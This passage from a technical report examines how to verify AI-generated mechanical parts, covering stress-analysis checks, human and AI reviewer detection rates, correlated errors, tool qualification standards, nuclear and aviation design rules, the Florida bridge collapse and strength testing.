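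The margin also depends on whether anyone will test the part. Sandia National Laboratories' *Mechanical Specification* sets the yield factor for metal at 1.32 with qualification or similar testing and 1.60 without it. The bar with correct 4 mm fillets would have a margin of +0.02 by the published equation at a factor of 1.32, which just passes, and −0.16 at 1.60, which fails.

Before signing, the analyst compares the FEA result with the hand estimate and explains any difference larger than a limit set beforehand, such as 10%. The size of the difference is often a clue:

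| FEA peak at the step | Compared with 179 MPa | An error that would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| 89 MPa | half | Bar extruded both ways, so 20 mm thick |
| 129 MPa | 28% lower | 23 kN entered instead of 32 kN |
| 281 MPa | 57% higher | 1 mm fillets |
| 358 MPa | double | Half the bar modelled to save time, but with the full load |
| Up 37% with each halving of element size | no fixed value | Fillets missing |

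The hand estimate may also be wrong, and the analyst should look for its error just as carefully. Two errors can also cancel. A bar 20 mm thick with 1 mm fillets would have a peak stress of about 141 MPa, which appears to pass comfortably. Checking the stretch would reveal the problem, because the thicker bar stretches only half as far as it should.

### How much credit NASA's low-stress parts deserve

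McClelland argues that generated parts are safer because they carry less stress. Nextgov's *NASA Uses AI to Design Mission Hardware* (2023) also reported his figure of almost ten times less. That is the top of the range he gave in the 2022 podcast, where he said three to ten times for the applications he had compared. He attributes the reduction to the optimiser, which spreads the stress over the whole part so that it has no sharp peaks.

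If a part really has such low stress, it can tolerate larger errors. Suppose a generated part has a peak stress of 60 MPa, about a third of the example bar's. Its yield margin is +2.2. If a shrunken fillet raised the peak by 57%, as in the bar, the margin would still be +1.0. The strength tests on McClelland's telescope brackets are consistent with this.

The comparison with human designers is less firm. According to NASA slides by McClelland, a senior design engineer spent two days on one telescope bracket, with McClelland doing the FEA, and no manufacturable design met the mass target. That is a fair test of speed, but a finished flight part would normally get far more than two days' work.

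The low stress also depends on the objective the engineer sets. McClelland prefers to maximise stiffness, because most Goddard structures need stiffness more than strength, and a part that is stiff enough often has strength to spare. If the engineer minimises mass instead, the software removes material until it reaches the safety factor or another limit. The resulting part may have little spare strength, so a reviewer should not assume that stress is low just because generative software made the shape.

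### What each level of independence can catch

Checks described as independent vary widely in what they share with the original analysis. A new analyst might rerun the existing model, build a new one in the same program, or work in a different organisation with a different method. The table shows which errors each check could catch, judged from what the check shares with the original rather than from measured detection rates.

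| Error | Same model, new analyst | New model, same solver | New model, method and organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip in the margin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 23 kN typed for 32 kN | Only if the analyst looks up the load | Yes | Yes |
| Older or simplified shape analysed | Only if the analyst measures it | Yes, if built from the released file | Yes, if built from the released file |
| Mesh too coarse at the fillet | Only if the analyst refines it | Probably | Probably |
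| Wrong value in the program's database | No | No | Yes |
| Unrealistic support chosen out of habit | Unlikely | Possibly | More likely |
| Requirement lists 32 kN, but the real load is 42 kN | No | No | Only if the organisation derives the load itself |

Reusing the designer's analysis file saves time but can make the check less independent. To speed up the specialists' checks on flight parts, which include dynamic analysis, McClelland suggests exporting the complete analysis file from Fusion for use in other versions of the NASTRAN solver. If the file includes the mesh, loads and supports, the specialists start from the designer's assumptions. To make the check more independent, they can keep the mesh but re-enter the loads, supports and material from the requirements.

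Shared errors limit what extra care can achieve. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 5% of serious errors lie in an input that both analyses use, so neither can catch them, and each analysis independently misses 10% of the rest. Together they miss 5% + 95% × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 6%. If the second analyst becomes twice as careful and misses only 5% of the rest, the total falls to about 5.5%. Removing the shared input instead cuts it to 1%. Looking up the loads again can therefore catch more errors than studying the same stress plot for longer.

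Full independence costs more and brings back the handovers that McClelland wants to avoid, in which a separate organisation can misunderstand the part. For many parts, a sensible compromise is to build a new model in the same program and add a hand calculation, which uses neither the program's solver nor its database. In some industries, the law requires a separate person or organisation, whatever the analyst thinks of the risk.

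## How many errors human and AI reviewers find

A second reviewer improves safety only by finding errors, and few researchers have measured how many errors reviewers find. The figures for structural engineers come mostly from simulations based on small surveys. For AI reviewers, the published results mostly show whether a design improved after the review, not the share of errors the reviewer caught.

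### What engineers catch in their own and each other's work

In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) studied three kinds of check: self-checking, a detailed check by an independent engineer, and an overview check of the whole design. Their data on self-checking came from undergraduates' exam answers, and the rest from surveys of practising engineers. They proposed formulas for how detection depends on the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience, but described the data as limited and the results as preliminary.

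In *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, Stewart (1992) simulated the design of a concrete beam many times, adding random errors at rates observed in people. Professional engineers misread a design chart about 2% of the time, and students got a single arithmetic step wrong about 1.3% of the time. The simulated designer reworked earlier steps whenever a result looked unreasonable, for example when the beam's depth differed from the correct value by more than 50%.

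| Type of slip | Errors per 100 designs, before self-correction | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.5 | 2.7 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 1.8 | 0.2 | 88% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 5.0 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Choosing the steel bars from a table | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1% |
| All types | 28.5 | 7.6 | 73% |

Errors involving tables made up 22% of the total before self-correction and 62% afterwards. A designer finds a misplaced decimal point because the result is absurd, but a value from the neighbouring row of a table usually gives a believable result. Nearly all errors in choosing bars went uncorrected because that was the last step and no plausibility check followed it.

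A shrunken fillet is similar to the misread table. If a designer accepts any radius within 50% of the intended 4 mm, they will reject a 1 mm fillet on the example bar but accept a 2 mm one, even though it cuts the bar's fatigue life to a third. The 73% is also probably optimistic, because the simulation compared the beam's depth with the correct answer, which a real designer doesn't have.

Supervision reduced errors modestly in another simulation. *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) modelled the design of a beam in an office building and looked at the steel in the top of the beam. With no checking, 78% of the designs were free of error. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and adding a supervisor raised it to 89%, so the supervisor corrected about a quarter of the faulty designs that remained after self-checking.

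Those corrections had a large effect relative to their number. They almost eliminated designs with dangerously little steel and cut the calculated probability of failure by a factor of roughly three to five. De Haan's earlier thesis, *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering* (2012), puts the factor at 2.4 to 4.0. The simulated supervisor only judged whether a result looked realistic, and after two failed attempts at correction the design went ahead with the wrong value. De Haan and colleagues warn that their error rates are quite subjective, so the results are useful only for comparing one process with another.

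*Error control in member design* used a simulated steel rafter and found that checks catching 60% to 90% of errors were the most effective, and that two separate checks often virtually eliminated failures from human error. If two such checks miss errors independently, 16% of errors get past both when each catches 60%, and 1% when each catches 90%. *Optimization of structural design checking* also weighed the cost and found that an independent check was worth adding when failure would be catastrophic.

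Evidence from hospitals, where staff often double-check medicines, is less encouraging. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) cites a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking led to fewer medication errors or less harm than single checking. A second check may still help, and giving a medicine is very different from reviewing a bracket. But the article's distinction between independent and "primed" checks applies to both tasks. In a primed check, the second person has seen the first person's answer, so they tend to look for confirmation and find fewer errors than someone who hasn't seen it.

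### Why a finished-looking model may get less scrutiny

An AI tool can also prime a reviewer through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The reviewer may follow wrong advice, or overlook a fault because the computer gave no warning. Researchers have studied automation bias mainly in fields such as aviation and medicine. No published trial seems to have given engineers CAD models with planted errors along with an AI tool's assurance that the models were sound, so the size of the effect in CAD review is unknown.

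The same gap exists for engineering drawings. Chen and Cheng (2026) reviewed the literature up to July 2026 in *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings*. They report that nobody has quantified the workload, the safety or the errors that several checkers have in common when people and AI share drawing checks.

There are still good reasons to expect the bias in CAD review. When a person builds a model by hand, rough geometry is often a sign of unfinished work, so a reviewer learns to look harder at a model with gaps and stray edges. Generative software and language models can produce clean surfaces whether or not the dimensions are right. The Xerox copier similarly replaced digits with sharp but incorrect ones.

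Reviewers may also have less time for each model. If a team evaluates 56 variants instead of 17 (the averages SimScale reported) and spends the same total time on review, each variant gets 30% as much time.

An AI check could make a review worse, as this example with invented rates shows. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 80 of 100 errors. The company adds an AI check that finds 50 of the 100, and the engineer then reviews the models knowing the AI verdict. If knowing the verdict cuts the engineer's detection rate to 40%, the engineer finds 20 of the 50 errors the AI missed. Together they find 70, ten fewer than the engineer found alone.

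In this example, the AI check helps only if the engineer still finds more than 60% of the remaining errors. If the engineer reviews the models before seeing the AI verdict, that rate could stay at 80%, and together they would find 90 errors. The order of the two checks then matters more than a moderate improvement in the AI.

A company can test whether its own reviewers miss more errors when they believe an AI check has found nothing wrong. It could plant errors such as a 3 mm fillet or a closed hole in familiar parts, tell half the reviewers that the parts passed an AI check, and tell the others nothing about AI. About 80 reviews in each group would give a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of planted errors found. Someone has to remove the altered models afterwards, since a forgotten one could reach production.

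### AI that inspects pictures of a CAD model

CADCodeVerify is a method that asks an AI model to inspect its own work. Alrashedy, Tambwekar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating CAD Code with Vision-Language Models for 3D Designs*, built it around a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a CadQuery script from a description, and running the script produces a shape.
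2. From the description, the model writes two to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the plate has four holes.
3. The model answers them using four images of the shape taken from different sides, a quarter turn apart. It can also answer "Unclear".
4. Any question not answered "Yes" becomes feedback for revising the script. If every answer is "Yes", the revision stops.

Alrashedy and colleagues tested the method on 200 described objects. With GPT-4, it reduced the average distance between the generated and intended surfaces by 7.3% compared with earlier work, and raised the share of scripts that ran by 5.5%. These gains are small, and they measure the results after revision, so they don't show what share of errors the model noticed or how often it objected to something correct. The researchers also aligned and rescaled each shape before measuring it, which hides errors in overall size.

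A reviewer should not treat the last "Yes" as approval. There are at most five questions, so a part with eight critical features could easily have some that no question covers. The questions are also only as precise as the description. If someone asks for "a stepped bar with fillets at the step", the obvious question is "Are there fillets at the step?", and the answer is "Yes" whether the radius is 4 mm or 1 mm.

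Image resolution is another limit. If the 200 mm bar fills an image 800 pixels wide, the outlines of a 3 mm fillet and a 4 mm fillet are less than two pixels apart at their furthest point. Those of a 1 mm fillet and a 4 mm fillet are about five pixels apart. A person would have much the same difficulty with the same image, but a program can read the radius directly from the B-rep.

For comparison, Alrashedy and colleagues also tried feedback based on measurements. They used FreeCAD to calculate properties such as width, height, volume and number of faces for the generated and reference shapes, then gave the language model the differences. They regard this as an upper limit on how well feedback can work, because it requires the correct shape. An engineer reviewing a change to an approved part has such a shape, so measurement is the better choice for that job.

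Newer models probably read images better than GPT-4, but Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness when their GPT-5.5-based system checked its work from images alone.

### AI and engineering drawings

Language models seem suited to checking drawings because the work involves a lot of reading and cross-referencing, but a single misread character can reverse the result. If the drawing of the example bar wrongly gives the fillet radius as 1 mm and the software reads it as 4 mm, the check misses the error. Misreading a correct 4 mm as 1 mm raises a false alarm.

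Chen and Cheng propose a three-layer design to limit the damage from such mistakes. In the first layer, software extracts dimensions, symbols and notes from the drawing and records where each came from and how certain the reading is. The second layer links these details to the relevant standards and requirements, then applies fixed numerical and logical rules outside the language model. The third layer coordinates the checks, records conflicting findings, and sends critical or uncertain ones to an authorised engineer.

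The language model may therefore find the clause that governs a tolerance, but ordinary code checks whether the number satisfies it. Chen and Cheng point out that language models can leave out exceptions, alter values or cite sources that don't support a claim, which are good reasons to divide the work this way.

Chen and Cheng tried parts of the design on five small cases. In one, the rules detected a tolerance mismatch that the researchers had introduced. In others, information was missing, and the correct response was to refer the question to an engineer instead of guessing. People transcribed the drawing data by hand, so the trial didn't test whether software can read a drawing reliably. It also produced no miss rate or false-alarm rate, and Chen and Cheng say the complete system needs independent validation.

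Even a perfect drawing check would miss some geometry errors. CAD programs can generate dimensions from the model, so a model with 1 mm fillets can produce a drawing that correctly states 1 mm. A reviewer would find the error only by comparing the model or the drawing with the requirement.

### When AI runs the stress analysis

Language-model agents can also set up and run FEA. Typically, the agent writes a script that meshes the part, selects surfaces for the supports and loads, runs the solver and reads a value from the results. People make plenty of errors in this work too. *Evaluation of Human and Organization Factors in Design of Marine Structures* (Bea, 1995) uses the FEA of critical details in ships as its worked example of assessing human error in design.

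The solver will accept any complete problem, even if it isn't the one the engineer meant. Suppose an engineer tells an agent that the example bar "is bolted at both ends and carries 32 kN", meaning that the bolts pull the ends apart. The agent instead fixes both ends and applies the 32 kN at the step in the middle. Each half then resists part of the load, so the average stress is 32 MPa in both halves, when it should be 80 MPa in the narrow half.

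The run finishes without an error, and refining the mesh doesn't change these averages. The reactions add up to 32 kN, so the usual check on the total passes. An engineer could find the problem by checking the two ends separately, where the reactions are 19.2 kN and 12.8 kN instead of 32 kN each, or by making a hand estimate beforehand.

An agent can also choose the wrong result from a correct analysis. If it is instructed to ignore false peaks near corners, it might discard the genuine peak of 179 MPa at the fillets and report the 80 MPa average as the maximum. Both examples are hypothetical, but the under-reinforced slab that CROSS described is a real case of the same kind of failure with conventional software.

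Automated checks can also reject sound designs. In the study by Son and colleagues, some designs failed early checks mainly because data was missing or wrongly named. An engineer therefore has to find out why a check failed before changing the part, since changing a sound shape could introduce a new error.

### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing, and 20% get through. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m:

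share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The table applies this to 1,000 models, 50 of which contain one serious error each.

| Correlation between misses | Share of errors both miss | Errors left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 |
| 1 | 20% | 10 |

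A correlation of 0.5 between reviewers' misses triples the number of errors that get through, even though each reviewer alone is as good as before. Human reviewers' misses can be correlated too. STRUCTURE magazine (2014) warns that people rule out alternative solutions too quickly. Two engineers trained in the same office may well rule out the same ones.

The problem is likely to be worse when an AI checker uses the same underlying model as the AI designer. As an invented example, suppose the designer's first draft of a set of parts contains 100 errors. Half come from misunderstandings built into the model, such as a wrong thread convention, and the model can't detect these. It finds 80% of the other half when it checks its work, so it corrects 40 errors before delivery and leaves 60.

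A separate checker based on the same model then examines the delivered parts. It can't detect the 50 misunderstandings but finds 8 of the other 10 errors, so it catches 8 of 60, or 13%. A checker that shares none of the misunderstandings and finds 80% of all errors would catch 48. Yet both checkers would find 80% of randomly planted errors of kinds they can both recognise. A planted-error test can therefore badly overstate the share of errors a checker will find in its own model's work.

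The share of errors common to human and AI reviewers is unknown and may be hard to establish. Aviation has faced a similar question with backup software written separately from the main program. According to the aviation software guideline DO-178B, quoted by National Academies Press, the degree of protection from differences between the two programs "is not usually measurable". Developers who want credit for this protection have to justify it to the US Federal Aviation Administration.

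In the UK, the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* says that for the checks requiring the most independence, the designer should record which language model they used, and the checker should avoid that model and any tool built on it. This advice can be hard to apply because many companies' tools are commercial models with a new interface, so two products with different names may run on the same model and miss the same errors.

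Switching to another company's model should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because both models may have been trained on the same tutorials and code examples. An ambiguous request, such as the one about the bar "bolted at both ends", may also lead both to the same error. A checker that starts from the original requirement list at least avoids errors introduced by the designer's prompt.

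### Which checks to give to an AI reviewer

The main argument for AI review is that it is inexpensive and not subject to fatigue. An engineer is unlikely to reread a whole calculation file after the fortieth small edit, but a language model can check it after every edit. It may catch a value given as 32 kN in the report and 23 kN in the analysis file, or a requirement with no matching test. Catching even half of these errors is useful if the engineer's own review stays as thorough as before.

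False alarms reduce that benefit. Suppose an AI reviewer examines the same 1,000 models, finds 40 of the 50 faulty ones, and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound ones. It raises 135 warnings, and only about 30% of them identify faulty models. An engineer who finds that most warnings are wrong may start to skim them. If a second reviewer has the same false-alarm rate and its false alarms are independent of the first's, adding it would raise the share of sound models flagged from 10% to 19%.

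The Institution of Structural Engineers accepts designers using language models to look for omissions and inconsistencies in their own reasoning. It strongly discourages using the models to approve a design without human review, because they lack the experience, judgement and understanding of context to recognise "subtle but serious errors". It also warns that language models make arithmetic mistakes, based partly on GPT-4 output from June 2025. That warning applies less now that agents can write and run code to do the calculation, but accurate calculation doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how a bracket is held.

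The table gives a reasonable division of the work, based on how each method can fail. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Check | Who or what should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fillet radius, hole diameter, units, number of solids | A script with fixed rules | It gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can test it on altered parts |
| Mismatches between report, drawing and requirement list | AI search, then a rule or a person to confirm | There is a lot of text, and each finding is quick to verify |
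| Missing requirements or untested load cases | AI suggestions added to an engineer's own list | AI may think of a case the engineer forgot, but may also miss one |
| Loads, supports and load paths | An engineer, with a hand calculation | A wrong assumption can still give a complete and consistent analysis |
| Whether a requirement is itself believable | An engineer who knows how the part will be used | The necessary information may not be in any file |

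An engineer can check an AI reviewer's warning about a fillet in seconds by measuring the fillet. No single measurement can confirm a report of no errors, so the engineer still has to do every check planned before the AI review.

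## Deciding who must check and when a physical test is needed

For many safety-critical parts, regulators and standards bodies set minimum requirements for who must check a design and when a real part must be tested under load. The main US nuclear and aircraft rules don't mention AI, so they apply to an AI-generated bracket in the same way as to one drawn by hand.

### Qualifying the tool or verifying its output

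A company can justify relying on a design tool in two ways. It can qualify the tool, which means collecting evidence that the tool works correctly for a stated use, or it can verify each output independently of the tool.

DO-178C, the aviation guideline for airborne software, makes this trade explicit. A tool needs qualification only if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A companion document from 2011, DO-330, sets out how to qualify it. The effort depends on what an error in the tool could do and how serious a failure of the aircraft's software would be. The levels run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

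| What an error in the tool could do | If software failure could be catastrophic | If its effects would be minor |
|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the company also relies on the tool to skip other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety systems in road vehicles, follows similar logic. The engineer asks whether a fault in the tool could introduce or hide an error, and how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect that error. If detection is very likely, the tool needs no qualification. If detection is unlikely, the company has to justify its confidence in the tool, for example by testing the tool or assessing how it was developed.

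Suppose an engineer applied this to a text-to-CAD tool that produces the example bar. If the engineer only looks at a rendered image, a 3 mm fillet could easily go unnoticed, and the tool would fall into the most demanding class. If a separate script measures the fillets, the thickness and every other critical dimension, the tool could fall into the class that needs no qualification. The engineer then has to trust the script, but a 30-line script is much easier to test than a language model.

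Neither DO-330 nor ISO 26262 requires anyone to do this for a mechanical part. DO-330 is written so that other industries can adopt it, but in aviation it applies through the rules for airborne software. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, while the strength of a suspension arm falls under other standards. A bracket manufacturer can use the same reasoning, but can't claim that either standard approves its CAD program.

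Qualification is also a poor fit for language models. The evidence applies to one version of a tool used in a stated way, but a vendor can replace an online model overnight, and the same request can produce a different script each time. A conventional program that always gives the same answer to the same input is a better candidate. For text-to-CAD and learned shape generators, verifying every output is more practical for now, as long as the verification covers every feature that matters.

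### US nuclear design control

The US federal rule for nuclear plants, Criterion III of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, requires plant owners to verify that a design is adequate. *Design Control*, a guide for inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, reprints the rule. Stress analysis is among the subjects it covers, and the permitted methods include a design review, an alternative or simplified calculation, and a suitable testing programme.

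The checkers must be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", but they may work for the same organisation. A colleague of the designer can therefore do the check, even with the same analysis program. The word "individuals" also suggests that an AI reviewer can't be the required checker, although it could help one. This is an inference from the wording, not an NRC ruling.

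If the owner uses a test instead of another method to verify a particular feature, the owner must test a prototype "under the most adverse design conditions". Pulling the example bar with 32 kN at room temperature would not be enough if the bar might carry load while hot in the plant.

Design changes need control measures "commensurate with those applied to the original design". If a language model widens one half of an approved bar, the edited design needs the same standard of checking as the original, however small the request. By default, the organisation that made the original design must also approve the change.

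The nuclear industry also has a way to accept ordinary commercial products, which Lara and colleagues call commercial-grade dedication. The buyer or a third party identifies the characteristics that a product's safety function depends on, then verifies them by inspection, test or analysis. In 2017, the NRC endorsed industry guidance for accepting commercial design and analysis programs in a similar way. This guidance brings tool qualification closer to mechanical engineering than DO-330 or ISO 26262 does, but it was written for conventional programs.

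These requirements may become more flexible. On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules that would let plant owners choose a new quality assurance framework instead of the existing one. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes the new framework as performance-based and graded, and says it would remove NRC oversight of suppliers where appropriate.

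A separate change would let owners alter some calculation methods without the NRC review they previously needed. In return, they would need an acceptable programme for verifying and validating the methods and assessing their uncertainty. The safety case would then depend less on review of each change of method and more on the quality of the owner's process. Appendix B was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in late August 2026.

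### When aircraft rules allow analysis alone

The US rule for large aeroplanes depends instead on whether anyone has tested a similar structure before. Section 25.307 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Proof of structure*, allows a manufacturer to rely on structural analysis only for structures "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". In other cases, the manufacturer must test the structure to loads high enough to verify its behaviour.

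*Proof of Structure* (2014), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one accepted way to comply with the rule. It is not mandatory, but the FAA lists it as active. According to the guidance, the rule's basic intent hasn't changed since the early 1940s. Under the rule, a structure must carry limit load, the highest load expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry ultimate load, normally 1.5 times limit load, without failing.

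How much testing the manufacturer needs depends largely on how closely the design resembles one it has already tested:

| Class of structure | Usual evidence |
|---|---|
| Nearly identical to a tested design | Analysis, supported by the earlier tests |
| Similar or comparable to a tested design | Analysis, the earlier tests and some new testing |
| Significantly different details, geometry, load paths or materials | Analysis and new strength tests to limit and ultimate load |

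According to the FAA, the old tests may be enough if, for example, an aircraft gets heavier and the manufacturer thickens some members to match but keeps the general geometry. The manufacturer may need more tests if a redesign changes the rib spacing and requires extensive changes to the computer model. By that standard, a generated bracket with branching struts in place of a machined plate would probably count as new structure because of its geometry and load paths. The same requirement would apply if a person had drawn the struts by hand.

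The rule also makes silent geometry changes more dangerous. Suppose a company has tested the example bar with 4 mm fillets and now releases a version 11 mm thick. The engineer may reasonably argue that the new bar is nearly identical and needs no test. If the AI tool also shrank the fillets to 1 mm, that argument is false, but nobody will know unless someone measures the fillets. Someone therefore has to compare the two models before the company decides to skip a test.

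The FAA accepts standard engineering formulas as reliable for structures with well-defined load paths, provided the engineer understands the formulas' limits. It regards finite element analysis of complex modern aircraft structures as reliable only when full-scale tests have validated it. The example bar is simple enough for the standard formulas because its load follows a single straight path, but an organic bracket usually isn't.

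The amount of testing also depends on what the failure would do to the aeroplane as a whole, and on whether a heavy item in the cabin could break loose and hurt someone. Even a modest bracket can therefore need serious evidence if it holds a galley oven.

The parallel rule for large helicopters, section 29.307 of the Code of Federal Regulations, explicitly applies the same requirement of past experience to fatigue analysis as well as static analysis. It also requires the manufacturer to account for the structure's operating environment. European rules for large aeroplanes are close to the US ones because the FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards* amended section 25.307 to match them. The amendment also clarified the test loads.

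### Separate organisations for UK highway structures

The UK standard for approving highway structures, CG 300, sorts bridges and similar structures into categories 0 to 3. For the simplest structures, another engineer from the same design team can do the check. Category 2 structures need a separate checking team, which may belong to the same company. For Category 3, which covers complex or unusual structures such as those with very long spans or novel features, the checking team must come from a separate organisation.

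The standard also requires an earlier agreement called approval in principle. Before detailed design, the designer submits the proposed structure, loads, design standards and methods of analysis to the approving authority for acceptance. Someone outside the design team can then question a wrong load before any software uses it, a chance that a checker who starts from the finished drawings may never get.

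CG 300 covers a machined bracket only if it forms part of a highway structure. Its categories are still a useful model for other industries because they require more independent checkers for more difficult structures. An engineer could reasonably treat an unfamiliar generated shape as a novel feature and move it up a category.

Even Category 3 doesn't guarantee different methods, because two companies may use the same analysis program or language model.

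### The Florida bridge that passed an independent review

On 15 March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami collapsed onto traffic on the road below. Six people died and ten were injured. The cause was conventional engineering error, and the 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed no part of the collapse to AI.

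The main span was a concrete truss 174 feet (53 m) long, with a single row of diagonal members between the deck and the roof. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, made calculation errors at the joint where the last diagonal met the deck, near the north end. It underestimated the load on the joint and overestimated the joint's capacity. With only one row of diagonals, the span had no other path for that load when the joint failed.

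Florida's transportation department required an independent peer review of the design. The firm Louis Berger did the review and approved the design without finding the errors. The NTSB called the review inadequate and listed it as a contributing cause.

The reviewer, Louis Berger, was a separate company and built its own computer model, so its check was independent by the usual measures. But it analysed only the completed bridge, not the stages of construction, and didn't check the joints between the truss members. The bridge failed at one of those joints during construction. Louis Berger had also agreed to a lower fee and a shorter schedule than it first proposed, and it lacked the state's required prequalification for this type of review.

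A project team therefore learns little from an outside firm's signature unless it knows what the firm reviewed. The team can reduce this risk by listing every critical feature and load stage and asking the reviewer to mark each one as checked or not checked. With such a list, the people who accepted the review could at least have seen that a joint was unmarked. For a generated bracket, the list should include the bolt holes, the places where struts meet, and any loads during transport or assembly.

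A second opportunity came after workers moved the span into place on 10 March. Cracks near the joint grew far beyond what is normal in such concrete. FIGG's engineer failed to recognise their significance and proposed tightening the steel bars in the diagonal again, and nobody independently reviewed the plan. The span fell while workers were tightening the bars. Under the nuclear rule on design changes, such a plan would have needed checks comparable to those on the original design. The NTSB also criticised the organisations involved for not stopping work and closing the road.

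### Professional responsibility for AI-drafted work

In many countries, a named engineer takes responsibility for a design by signing or sealing it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), an ethics case from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), considers what this requires when AI drafts the plans. The case is about an unnamed engineer and is not an accident or incident report.

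An engineer has to produce plans for modifying groundwater infrastructure and a report on a contaminant. The mentor who used to review the engineer's work has retired, so the engineer turns to AI tools that are new to the market. The engineer checks the AI-drafted report thoroughly but only skims the plans. The client then finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations require.

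NSPE's ethics board concluded that the engineer acted unethically by failing to maintain "responsible charge" of the AI tool and its output before sealing the document and giving it to the client. The board did not object to AI-assisted drafting in itself, but it thought AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires active involvement from conception to completion, and reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them doesn't satisfy it. An engineer could measure every feature of a finished text-to-CAD model and still fall short of the definition, because the engineer didn't make the design decisions.

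A sensible way to meet both demands is for the engineer to set the loads, materials, critical dimensions and safety factors before the tool starts, choose between the alternatives it offers, and then verify the result. The board compares the tool to an engineering intern. The engineer gives an intern guidelines and constraints, and questions the intern's recommendations before accepting them.

The opinion is less clear about whether the engineer has to tell the client about using AI. The discussion says that AI shaped the documents so much that disclosure was warranted, but the conclusion says there is no professional or ethical duty to disclose unless the contract requires it. An engineer can avoid the problem by recording the tool and its version with the design, since the checker needs that information anyway.

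More recent guidance, *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) from the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a US association of engineering companies, similarly advises firms to require human review of AI-generated work before it influences a project decision. It also advises them to define which activities always need professional review, and to be ready to explain how they reached and checked each engineering decision.

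The advice is based on a literature review and 21 interviews, so it is informed opinion rather than measured results, and it isn't specific to CAD. Some interviewees had seen infrastructure owners add AI clauses to their contracts on matters such as disclosure, approval and confidentiality. ACEC Research Institute expects that, as AI output improves, engineers will spend less effort on obvious errors and more on subtle ones that look reasonable. A 3 mm fillet in place of a 4 mm one is already an error of this subtle kind.

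### What a strength test adds

A physical test can expose errors that every analyst shares, because the metal responds to its actual shape and the result doesn't depend on the CAD program, the finite element mesh or the assumed material strength. The test still depends on people choosing the right loads and supports, and a test engineer who copies the 23 kN load from the design file will repeat the designer's mistake.

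Two kinds of strength test are common. In a proof test, a workshop loads each part, or a sample of parts, somewhat above the service load and uses those that pass. In a test to failure, engineers increase the load on a part until it breaks, which shows how far its strength exceeded the service load.

Airbus's test of the A380 wing shows why regulators still want test evidence from experienced manufacturers. In February 2006, engineers in Toulouse bent the wings of a full-size test airframe towards ultimate load, which is 1.5 times limit load. Analysis had predicted that the wing would carry that load, but it broke between the two engines at 1.45 to 1.5 times limit load, within about 3% of the target. Airbus strengthened the wing, and the aircraft received certification that December.

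Airbus's engineering head presented the small gap as proof of how accurate the computer model was, and a 3% error is very good for such a complex structure. But aircraft designers remove as much weight as they can, which leaves little margin for even a small error. The same applies to a generated part if the engineer told the software to minimise mass.

A test can be useful even if the part doesn't break. The FAA asks manufacturers to investigate any disagreement between test and analysis, even if the structure survives ultimate load. If a bracket passes but bends 30% more than predicted, the model of it is wrong, and the bracket might fail under the next load case. To make this comparison, the engineer has to write down the predicted stretch, strain and failure load before the test.

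### A strength test can miss a shrunken fillet

A static test can be falsely reassuring, as the example bar shows. With a limit load of 32 kN, the ultimate load under the aircraft rule would be 48 kN. The average stress in the narrow half would then be 120 MPa, well below the assumed breaking strength of 290 MPa. If the aluminium is ductile, a bar with 1 mm fillets would probably carry 48 kN as well as one with 4 mm fillets, even though its fatigue life would be much shorter.

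Measuring the overall stretch wouldn't help, because smaller fillets change it by well under 1%. A strain gauge, a small sensor glued to the surface, could reveal the higher stress if someone put it exactly at the fillet. Gauges on the flat parts of the bar would read almost the same with either fillet size.

A fatigue test would expose the error much more clearly. If the correct bar lasts about a million cycles, a machine applying ten cycles a second would break it in about 28 hours. The bar with 1 mm fillets would break after about three hours. Real parts usually take longer to test because they are larger, face several kinds of load or have to survive many more cycles.

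Proof testing can also miss geometry errors. Suppose a workshop pulls each bar with 40 kN, 1.25 times the service load, and rejects those that break. A bar made only 5 mm thick, half the intended thickness, would have an average stress of 200 MPa. That is still below the assumed yield allowable of 241 MPa, so the bar would probably survive. But it would stretch about 0.48 mm, compared with 0.24 mm for a correct bar. A workshop that records the stretch would reject it immediately, while one that records only "passed" would ship it.

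### Measuring the finished part

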